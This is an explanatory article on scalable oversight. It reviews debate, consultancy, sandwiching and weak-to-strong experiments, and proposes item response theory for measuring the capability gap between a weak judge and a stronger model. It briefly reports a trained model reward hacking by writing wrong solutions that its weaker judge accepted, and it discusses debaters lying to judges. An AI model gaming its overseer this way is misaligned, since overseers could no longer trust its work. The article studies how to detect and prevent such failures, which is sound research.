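# Measuring the capability gap between overseer and overseen with psychometrics

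## Weak judges, strong models and the gap between them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model rate their work, and training pushes the models towards whatever earns high ratings. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These people must reward or reject work they could not have done themselves. Researchers have proposed several protocols to help such raters, and test them by having a weak judge supervise a stronger model, the prover. How well a protocol works probably depends on the capability gap, which is how much stronger the prover is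 than the judge. Psychometrics, which measures human abilities through tests, has methods for measuring this gap.

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a one-off exam, because the model has many attempts in which to find them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the solutions' accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This reward hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge. The researchers could detect it only by checking solutions against an answer key that was not used in training, and no such key exists for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research.

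### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second model do part of the judge's work. Two equally capable models each answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once Alice raises it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. In later studies, experimenters often assign the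 two models opposite answers, or have one model propose an answer and the other criticise it.

In another of their examples, an ideal case, the debate is about how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, but can settle a count they could never have done themselves. If every debate went like this, the capability gap would hardly matter, because any judge who could manage the last step would be good enough, however strong the provers. Irving and colleagues offer such cases only as analogies, and the size of the gap may matter a good deal when real judges assess arguments in ordinary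 language.

Consultancy is the usual baseline. A single model argues for one answer to a judge, who can question it. The experimenter assigns the model the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a fluent adviser may be wrong and nobody argues back. Because half the assigned answers are wrong, consultancy is probably not hard to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Comparing a protocol with the same judge answering alone is a stiffer test.

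### Sandwiching

Testing whether a protocol works requires someone who knows the right answer and keeps it from the judge. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design for this called sandwiching. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, with whatever help it can get from the model. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as expert software engineers have trained it. In another, people who know only one of two languages oversee a translation model. The experts give no help during the process, and their judgments serve as the reference answer at the end.

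The design lets researchers practice oversight on a model that some people can still check, so they can count the overseer's errors and try again. The systems that most worry the field would outperform every available expert. Nobody could then say whether an overseer had judged correctly, and mistakes would be discovered through their consequences. Cotra expected success to carry over to stronger models, and in an appendix to the same post saw no particular reason why aids that work in several domains, and for people at several levels of ability, should fail once a model passes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This argument extrapolates from gaps that researchers have tried to gaps that they have not, so its reliability depends on how well they know the size of the gaps they tried.

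Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts. Some questions came from academic and professional exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants who could chat with an unreliable language model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

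The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each task. On the exam questions, the excluded person had scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four; on the stories, it was 89% against 49%. Both had also outperformed the model. Keeping them would have violated the design's assumption that the judge lacks something the model can provide. A sandwiching experiment therefore depends on a claim about everyone's ability, made before the protocol begins.

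### The comparability problem

Suppose a laboratory takes one pair of models and runs debates on two kinds of question, reading comprehension and mathematics. The judge gets more reading questions right with the debate than without it, but does no better on mathematics. The domain may explain the difference, because a judge can check a claim about a story against a quotation but has no such easy check on a step in a proof. The capability gap between the models may also explain it. The same two models may be far apart in reading and close together in mathematics, and debate may help only above some minimum gap, or only below some maximum. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because changing the domain also changed the gap.

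Published results largely fit this pattern. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat unaided answering on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, except with their weakest judge. It brought small gains or none on a group of tasks that included mathematics and logic. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on mathematics. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic, and the model's accuracy peaked a little higher. This is encouraging for debate in mathematics, but it does not overturn the 2024 result, because the two studies used different models and forms of debate, and the later one measured the effects of training while the earlier one measured the judge's accuracy on finished transcripts.

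Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) faced the same obstacle in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They did not try to fully reconcile the earlier findings, because the studies used different protocols, tasks and judges. In their own pairs of models, the gap between judge and prover changed with the domain. Measured by the share of problems each model could solve alone, the gap was 9 to 13 percentage points on programming tasks and 32 to 50 points on abstract grid puzzles.

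Even those percentages are an unreliable measure of the gap between two models. Models with different abilities will look nearly equal on a test so easy that both score close to 100%, or so hard that both are guessing. Ten points on a reading test and ten points on a mathematics test may therefore represent quite different gaps in ability, depending on how hard each test is. Comparing gaps across domains requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of questions.

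### An ability seen only through answers

Psychometrics has dealt with this difficulty in human testing for over a century. It studies latent traits, such as skill in arithmetic, which examiners can't observe directly and have to infer from people's answers. A pupil who gets seven out of ten sums right would probably score lower on ten harder sums, even with the same ability. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

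*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI benchmark has the same structure as a school exam. Both produce a table of test-takers by questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. The paper also shows that raw scores can be badly misleading. About 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, contain errors, including ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and a grading rule that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Without the faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth of eleven models to second. An experimenter who used the original ranking to choose a weak judge could have picked one of the strongest models on the list.

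The claim that a prover is far stronger than its judge at mathematics is about their latent abilities. It predicts how the two would do on problems they have not yet been given, including the ones they are about to debate. A difference in scores is evidence for the claim, though sometimes poor evidence. "Ability" here means a regularity in the answers, so a language model can have it without having a mind like a pupil's. Where the answers show no such regularity, the measurement fails.

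The claim also needs to include the kind of task, since a model can be far ahead of another in one domain and level with it in another. Benchmark makers have often been careless about this. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, roughly 22% of which were published without a definition of what they measure.

### Ability, information and tools

A judge and a prover can differ in access to information as well as in ability. Michael and colleagues had debaters with access to a short story argue about it before a judge who had not read it. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. In the debates between people, judges and debaters came from the same pool of 19 participants, so any difference in ability between the two roles was incidental.

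That kind of gap closes as soon as the judge gets the document. Michael and colleagues saw that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the entire story, and they gave the judge a small penalty for each extra round. In the reading tasks that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024, every judge did best when given the article itself rather than a debate about it. An ability gap does not close this way. A weak mathematician with the same problem and textbook as a strong one will still be behind.

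Tools and time are more like documents. A prover that can run code has an advantage over a judge that cannot, and the experimenter can remove it by giving both the same software. The people in AISI's example could run the code to see whether it works, but they might still be unable to tell whether it is well designed. Bowman's readers had only five minutes, but they could presumably read as well as anyone. The capability gap in the strict sense is what remains when judge and prover have the same materials, the same tools and enough time. Knowledge a model has from training counts as ability because the model can use it on every question, whereas a document is supplied for a single question.

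Debate can help with the two kinds of gap in different ways. If the judge lacks a text, a debater can quote the decisive sentence. A judge who lacks ability may already have everything relevant on the page but still has to follow the reasoning. Success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence that debate would help a judge who cannot follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, arguing that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should reflect those differences.

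Hidden texts do have practical advantages, because the experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing, can vary how much of it to reveal, and can check the answer. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* recommends partial observability, in which the judge does not see everything the prover did, as a proxy for human limitations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) regard every current way of creating the asymmetry as an imperfect proxy, including their own. They chose their models by general benchmark rankings and also tested what each judge knew before the debate.

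AISI's agenda includes better tests of oversight as a separate research need. The institute wants benchmarks for work that people struggle to evaluate because they lack expertise, money or time, including work with no single checkable answer, such as research advice. People who want to improve an oversight method need these benchmarks to see where it goes wrong. AISI also asks for datasets that are realistic proxies for future alignment problems and on which results stay flat or get worse as models scale up, a question on which it knows of no earlier work. It wants a benchmark of research advice on which scores do not simply rise with general AI progress. In the companion agenda on human supervision, AISI calls for trials of oversight protocols with human participants. To compare results from these trials with those from model judges, researchers would need an ability scale that covers both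 people and models.

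## How experiments have set the gap so far

Experimenters have created the gap between judge and prover in four main ways: hiding a text from the judge, using a smaller model as the judge, giving a tool only to the prover, and recruiting non-experts as judges. Each method fixes one difference and leaves others to vary. Most studies report how often the judge was right, which depends on the protocol, the gap and the difficulty of the questions.

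### Hiding the text

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The stories were science fiction, so judges were unlikely to know the answers in advance, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters a turn, and the average debate showed the judge 3.5% of the story.

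Michael and colleagues did not control how good the judges were. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the top half were right at least 90% of the time, against 84% for the whole group. Every judge lacked the same information, so the spread in accuracy must have come from something else, such as careful reading, reasoning or luck. Michael and colleagues call the difference in information a limited kind of expertise gap and doubt that the result would necessarily carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

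*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset with language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% when they saw only the question and its two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, the judge and debaters differed only in access to the story, which Khan and colleagues list as a limitation. They also gave identical transcripts to weaker models, which judged less accurately. These weaker judges differed from the debaters in ability as well as information, but nobody measured the size of the ability gap.

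The design also depended on a tool that marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story. Judges did worse without it because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Debates about a proof or a scientific claim would need another kind of checkable evidence.

### Smaller models as judges

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues varied the kind of gap because they wanted it to come from several capabilities and not from hidden information alone. They built nine tasks of three types, each with 128 questions, and reduced every question to a choice between the right answer and a wrong one.

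| Type | Datasets | What separated judge and prover |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation as the article | Only the prover saw the article; most judges were also weaker models |
| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (grade-school mathematics); PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods); GPQA without the explanation | Most judges were weaker models |
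| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Nothing, since only the prover's own model could read images |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the prover in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on both the extractive and the closed tasks. On the extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B.

The closed tasks are more informative about ability because everyone had the same material. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 did better with one (p = 0.037, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if debate had no effect). For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn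 from. If so, debate helps only when the gap is moderate. This is plausible, but the evidence is four judges from two companies, ranked by general reputation, and nobody knew how far each one was from the prover in logic or science.

In another part of the study, the prover argued for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones. In consultancy, the judge was about as easy to convince when the prover had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. In debate, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly on extractive tasks.

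Replacing one model with another changes more than ability. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo was especially likely to change its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general capabilities would suggest, perhaps because they favored the style of other Gemini models. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train these models mostly to answer questions, so judging a debate is further from their training. A model's solo score, which Elasky and colleagues later used to express the gap, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it judges.

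Their analysis of errors supports the same conclusion. They read twelve debates on logic problems in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging its own copies, reached the wrong verdict. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The judge failed to use these rebuttals even though there was no capability gap between it and the debaters.

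GPQA comes closest to a comparison that changes only the kind of gap, because it was used both with and without a hidden explanation. But the explanation also made the questions much easier for the debaters, so the two versions differ in difficulty too.

### Withholding tools and reasoning

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some provers but not to the judge. They used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. A tool is easy to add or remove, so in principle an experimenter could run the same two models with and without it and attribute any change to the tool.

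The experiment did not isolate the effect of the calculator, though. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the provers were larger or newer models that had a calculator in two of the five cases. The main results average over all five. A calculator would also have been little help in spotting the wrong solutions, since the instructions for generating them asked for conceptual mistakes, such as reading "more" as "less", on the grounds that debaters with calculators would not make arithmetic mistakes.

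Experimenters can also withhold reasoning steps from the judge. Kenton and colleagues let the debaters think privately before writing, while the judges in the main experiments gave their verdicts immediately. Letting the judges reason first made no significant difference or made them worse, so the restriction hardly handicapped those models. Experimenters who withhold something from the judge need to check that the judge does worse without it.

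### Choosing people who are not experts

Human judges are the closest stand-in for the people who will oversee real systems. Recruiting non-experts limits the judges' knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't control for reading speed, general reasoning, patience or motivation. Bowman and colleagues had to exclude a participant from each task for outscoring the model. Khan and colleagues instead selected for better judges, keeping 21 of 30 recruits based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The selection didn't use the answer key, but the remaining judges were probably better than the average recruit by some unknown amount.

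The capability gap to the same prover can also differ between human and model judges. In the study by Khan and colleagues, neither group had access to the stories, and humans were 12 percentage points more accurate than models both with and without a debate. Carro and colleagues later found that human and model judges also respond differently to debate, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

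### Performance gap recovered

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied oversight without debate. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so they could vary the gap in many steps, though they measured those steps in compute rather than ability.

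Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and the well-taught large one that the badly taught large one covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%. The gap is 30 points, and the large model trained on the small model's labels has covered 15 of them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. If it had only copied its supervisor, PGR would be 0%. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% after they changed the training to reward confident disagreement with the supervisor. When they trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about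 10%.

Khan and colleagues adapted the ratio to debate. Their model judge scored 48% without the story, 92.5% with the story, and 75.6% with a debate instead. The first two scores are the bottom and top of the scale, so debate recovered 27.6 of the 44.5 points between them, or 62%. They report about 60% on a larger set of questions.

For human judges, the share of the gap that debate recovers (PGR) depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, even though the judges' verdicts stay the same. Judges scored 60% without a debate and 88% with one. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the story, but an earlier study had found that such readers scored 89%, which Khan and colleagues regard as a lower bound. With 89% as the ceiling, PGR is 97%. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for similar questions, after their debaters had rated some of the official answers as arguable or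 wrong. That ceiling lowers PGR to 86%, and a ceiling of 100% would lower it to 70%.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to ranking protocols by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who believes everything can score well when the prover is free to choose its answer. On a sample of grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would be more than 90% accurate without doing any overseeing. That score would hide the protocol's failure to catch a prover that lies.

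They propose to measure how much better a prover does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, and call this the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the prover argue for it, and p(false) is the equivalent for the wrong answer. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful prover with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. ASD is the difference between the natural logarithms of these, −0.22 and −0.51, which is 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so its ASD is zero.

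Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reported their results using a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2, because logarithms go to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero. The judge alone scored 1.24, simultaneous debate scored 1.38 to 1.42, and consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The first two results convert directly into the average probability that the judge gave to the right answer, which was about 81% alone and 85% with debate. This gain is modest, and the experiment had only one judge.

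ASD measures a protocol's effect on the prover's incentives, not the capability gap. A judge who already knows most of the answers will get a high score without help. PGR has a gap in its denominator but reports only the fraction covered, so a PGR of 50% could mean 15 points out of 30 or one point out of two.

### Where percentages break down

When a question has two options, a judge who knows nothing will still be right about half the time. A judge who knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 60%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in score. If Gemini 1.5 Pro also guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its 71% on the multimodal questions would mean that it knew the answer to 42% of them.

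Chance also makes the gap harder to measure. Someone guessing on 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task, will usually score between 41% and 59%, so a single task cannot reliably distinguish a judge who knows nothing from one who knows a tenth of the answers. Pooling tasks, as they did, gives a steadier figure but mixes domains in which the gap may differ.

If a judge is right 90% of the time alone, no protocol can add more than ten percentage points. Equal gains in accuracy also mean different things depending on where they start. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the judge's errors, while going from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. Item response models handle this by converting accuracy into logits.

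Ratios such as PGR become unstable when the weak and strong models score almost the same. Suppose the weak model scores 96% on a test of 200 questions and the ceiling is 97%, a difference of two questions. A student that scores 98% has a PGR of 200%, and one that scores 95% has a PGR of −100%. The research group EleutherAI had this problem when it repeated the experiments of Burns and colleagues with open models. On four of its 25 datasets, all the models scored above 0.999 out of a maximum of 1, and the group left these datasets out. It also cut some extremely low PGR values off one of its graphs.

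PGR can exceed 100% for a less alarming reason, because the "ceiling" is only the score of one model trained in one way, and another training method may beat it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports values at or above 100% on some models and datasets. This may be a real success for the training method, but it means the ratio's denominator was not the full distance to what the strong model could do.

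### The case for simple measures

Burns and colleagues point out that their set-up works with any pair of models on any task of interest and needs no human participants, so researchers get results quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents do the research, with performance gap recovered (PGR) as their target. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, which would be impractical if each attempt needed a panel of human judges.

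Wen and colleagues also avoided the worst failures of the ratio by picking a weak model that did better than guessing and a strong model that did much better than the weak one. Any experimenter can check both conditions before running a debate.

Simple measures are also easy to check. A reader who doubts the ceiling for Khan's human judges can substitute another and redo the calculation above, which needs only three percentages. An ability estimate from a statistical model is harder to check because it depends on assumptions about how ability and difficulty produce answers.

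The strongest argument for using task scores is that they directly measure performance on the task in question. Comparing a judge's accuracy on a particular set of logic problems with and without debate shows whether debate helps that judge with those problems, and this doesn't require assuming that "reasoning" is a single ability. But the result may not hold in other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

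## Ability and difficulty in item response models

The simplest model in item response theory (IRT), which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question, or item, a difficulty, b. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

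The unit is the logit. The odds of success are P / (1 − P), and in the Rasch model their natural logarithm is exactly θ − b. One more logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on any item. The capability gap is the prover's ability minus the judge's:

gap = θ(prover) − θ(judge)

### One gap, many percentages

Suppose the prover has an ability of 1 and the judge an ability of 0. Their accuracy depends on the difficulty of the items:

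| Item difficulty | Prover | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 points |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The gap is one logit in every row, even the last, where the two models look nearly equal.

The formula can also convert a score back to log-odds. A score of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94 and a score of 90% to 2.20, a gap of 0.75 logits. The same five-point difference between 55% and 50% is only 0.20 logits, because 55% corresponds to 0.20 and 50% to zero.

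This shortcut assumes all the items are equally hard. Suppose half of them have a difficulty of −3 and the other half 3. The prover in the table gets 98% of the easy items and 12% of the hard ones, which averages 55%. The judge gets 95% and 5%, which averages 50%. The shortcut gives a gap of 0.20 logits, but the true gap is 1. Under the Rasch model, any spread in difficulty makes the shortcut understate the gap, and a wider spread generally increases the error. Two benchmarks with different mixes of easy and hard questions can therefore give different gaps for the same pair of models, even after the conversion to logits. Avoiding this requires estimating each item's difficulty.

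### Discrimination

Questions also differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. A question about an obscure fact may depend mostly on whether the fact happened to be in a model's training data. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

On an item of difficulty 0, the chances of success for the prover and judge from the table differ by 12 percentage points if a is 0.5, 23 if a is 1, and 38 if a is 2. If a is 0, every model has the same chance of success, so the item is useless for measuring ability.

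The difference in log-odds between the two models is now a times the gap, so it varies from item to item, which makes published abilities easy to misread. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a 2PL model to each subject in MMLU, a test of school and college subjects. They chose the unit so that abilities on a public leaderboard had a standard deviation of 1, and followed a common convention of multiplying a by 1.702. At their average discriminations, a gap of one unit is about 3.3 logits on an average item in high school government and politics, but about 0.27 logits in high school mathematics. They warn that abilities in different subjects are not directly comparable. Comparing them requires a further step called linking.

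### Guessing

The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for lucky guesses by adding a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

If weak models guess at random, the floor c is about 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two. Most debate experiments give the judge two options. With a floor of 0.5, the prover and judge in the example would score 87% and 75% on an item of difficulty 0, which reduces the difference between them from 23 points to 12.

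Guessing also changes how percentages convert to logits. The experimenter must first estimate the share of answers a model knew, which is (score − c) / (1 − c). On equally hard two-option questions, 95% and 90% become 90% and 80%, a gap of 0.81 logits. But 55% and 50% become 10% and 0%, and the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. A judge scoring at chance could be slightly or much weaker than the prover, and the experimenter can't tell which from those two scores.

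Some researchers add a fourth parameter for items that even the strongest models sometimes get wrong. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), for example, uses a model with both a floor and a ceiling. Each extra parameter makes the curve more realistic, but there may be little data to estimate it from.

### What the Rasch model gains by leaving discrimination out

In the Rasch model, the prover's odds of success on an item of difficulty b are e^(θ(prover) − b) and the judge's are e^(θ(judge) − b). Dividing the prover's odds by the judge's cancels b and leaves e^(gap). Any set of items that fits the model should therefore give the same gap, apart from sampling error. Rasch called this specific objectivity.

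In the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains everything the test can reveal about an AI model's ability. If two AI models each get 60 of the same 100 items right, they have the same estimated ability, whichever 60 they were. In the 2PL model, a right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so it also matters which items were answered correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, proves that among item response models based on ability minus difficulty (θ − b), only the Rasch model makes the total score a sufficient statistic for ability. Anyone who treats accuracy as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming the Rasch model.

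The most important advantage of item response models for comparing gaps is that they can provide an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A ranking shows which of two AI models is stronger, but not by how much, so it can't show whether two pairs are equally far apart. Rasch abilities form an interval scale when the Rasch model fits the data, because a one-logit increase in ability has the same effect on the odds of a correct answer for every item. In the 2PL model, that effect varies by item, and researchers set the unit by convention. Equal differences on the 2PL scale represent equal gaps in ability only if the assumed item response curves are right.

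Psychometricians disagree about what to do when items differ in discrimination. According to Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (2025), followers of Rasch discard the items that don't fit, because they hold that a test with such items does not measure a single thing. Others keep the items and model their discrimination, because discarding them loses information. The case for Rasch is stronger when the aim is to match gaps than when it is only to rank models. But real benchmarks can fit the Rasch model poorly. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, and a plain total counts those questions as much as the others. It is sensible to fit both the Rasch model and one that lets discrimination vary, and see whether the gap changes much.

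Language models also allow a test of the interval scale that is nearly impossible with people. A pupil who sees the same question twice will remember it. A language model that samples its answers at random can take the question hundreds of times afresh, so researchers can estimate its chance of success directly. They can then check a condition called double cancellation. Suppose model A does at least as well on item 2 as model B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as model C does on item 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then:

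A − b₂ ≥ B − b₁ and B − b₃ ≥ C − b₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives A − b₃ ≥ C − b₁, so A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If A clearly does worse, no set of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the results.

Stanford AIMS Lab also cautions that researchers can make almost any data pass the test by deleting enough items, so they need a principled reason for each deletion. It adds that passing doesn't show that the scale measures the intended ability. For example, a coding benchmark whose problems have leaked into training data might still give an interval scale, but of memorization rather than coding ability.

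### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Item response models are fitted to a matrix with a row for each AI model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a matrix of 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Some cells can be empty, because an AI model's ability can be estimated from whichever calibrated items it answered.

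Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known at the start. The software looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. For the Rasch model this means maximizing the log-likelihood, a sum over all models i and items j in which Y is the mark, 1 or 0:

ℓ = Σ [Y(θᵢ − bⱼ) − log(1 + e^(θᵢ − bⱼ))]

If a model got 60 items right and the current estimates predict 52, the software raises its estimate of the model's ability. If fewer models solved an item than predicted, it raises its estimate of the item's difficulty. It repeats these corrections until the predictions match the totals.

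The answers alone don't determine the origin of the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Researchers therefore choose an origin, often by setting the average ability to zero. A model at zero is then average for that group, and adding stronger models to the matrix will lower its score. This choice doesn't affect the capability gap, because the gap is a difference between two abilities.

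The unit is a bigger problem. In the 2PL model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doubles the gap. A report that a prover is "1.5 above" its judge is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the unit was set. The Rasch model avoids this by fixing every discrimination at 1.

There are three common ways to fit these models. Joint estimation estimates all abilities and difficulties at once. On a short test this biases the difficulties, and adding test-takers doesn't remove the bias, although Truong and Koyejo consider it small in practice with more than 100 items. Conditional estimation uses each test-taker's total score to remove abilities from the calculation, which works only for the Rasch model. Marginal estimation assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages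 over it. A bell curve may suit a large group of pupils better than a collection of language models with a few leaders and a long tail of weaker ones.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of software. In simulations with known true values, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Python package py-irt was substantially less accurate than the alternatives, and left it out of the tests on real benchmarks.

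Fitting a model to individual items can correct errors in a ranking based on average scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, tested GPT 5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, 2.3% of attempts failed for technical reasons, such as an answer that was cut off. Counting these attempts as wrong ranked the highest level below the next one down, while treating them as missing ranked it above. Failures were more common on hard prompts, so averaging only the completed attempts would have scored the model on an easier set of prompts. The IRT estimate accounts for this difference in difficulty.

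### How precisely a test measures the gap

Each item contributes information about a model's ability, and these contributions add up. An item contributes P(1 − P) in the Rasch model and a²P(1 − P) in the 2PL model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information.

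In the Rasch model, an item's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is largest when P is 50%, so the best items for measuring an AI model are those it gets right half the time. A hundred such items give a standard error of 0.20 logits, while a hundred items it gets right 95% of the time give 0.46, so easy benchmarks measure a strong prover imprecisely.

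The gap carries the errors of both models:

SE(gap) = √(SE(prover)² + SE(judge)²)

If the prover and judge from the table each answer 100 items of difficulty 0.5, halfway between their abilities, each ability estimate has a standard error of about 0.21, and the estimated gap has one of about 0.29. A 95% confidence interval around the true gap of 1 would run from about 0.4 to 1.6. Narrowing it to between 0.8 and 1.2 would take about 820 items. Two-option questions give less precise estimates because guessing adds noise. When a model has an even chance of knowing the answer, such a question gives only a third as much information as one that can't be guessed.

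This makes it hard to match gaps across domains. An experimenter with 100 questions in each domain could easily treat two pairs of models as matched when their true gaps differ by half a logit. Ranking models has the same problem. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* found that on a standard leaderboard of 12 models, only a small fraction of the pairs could be statistically distinguished.

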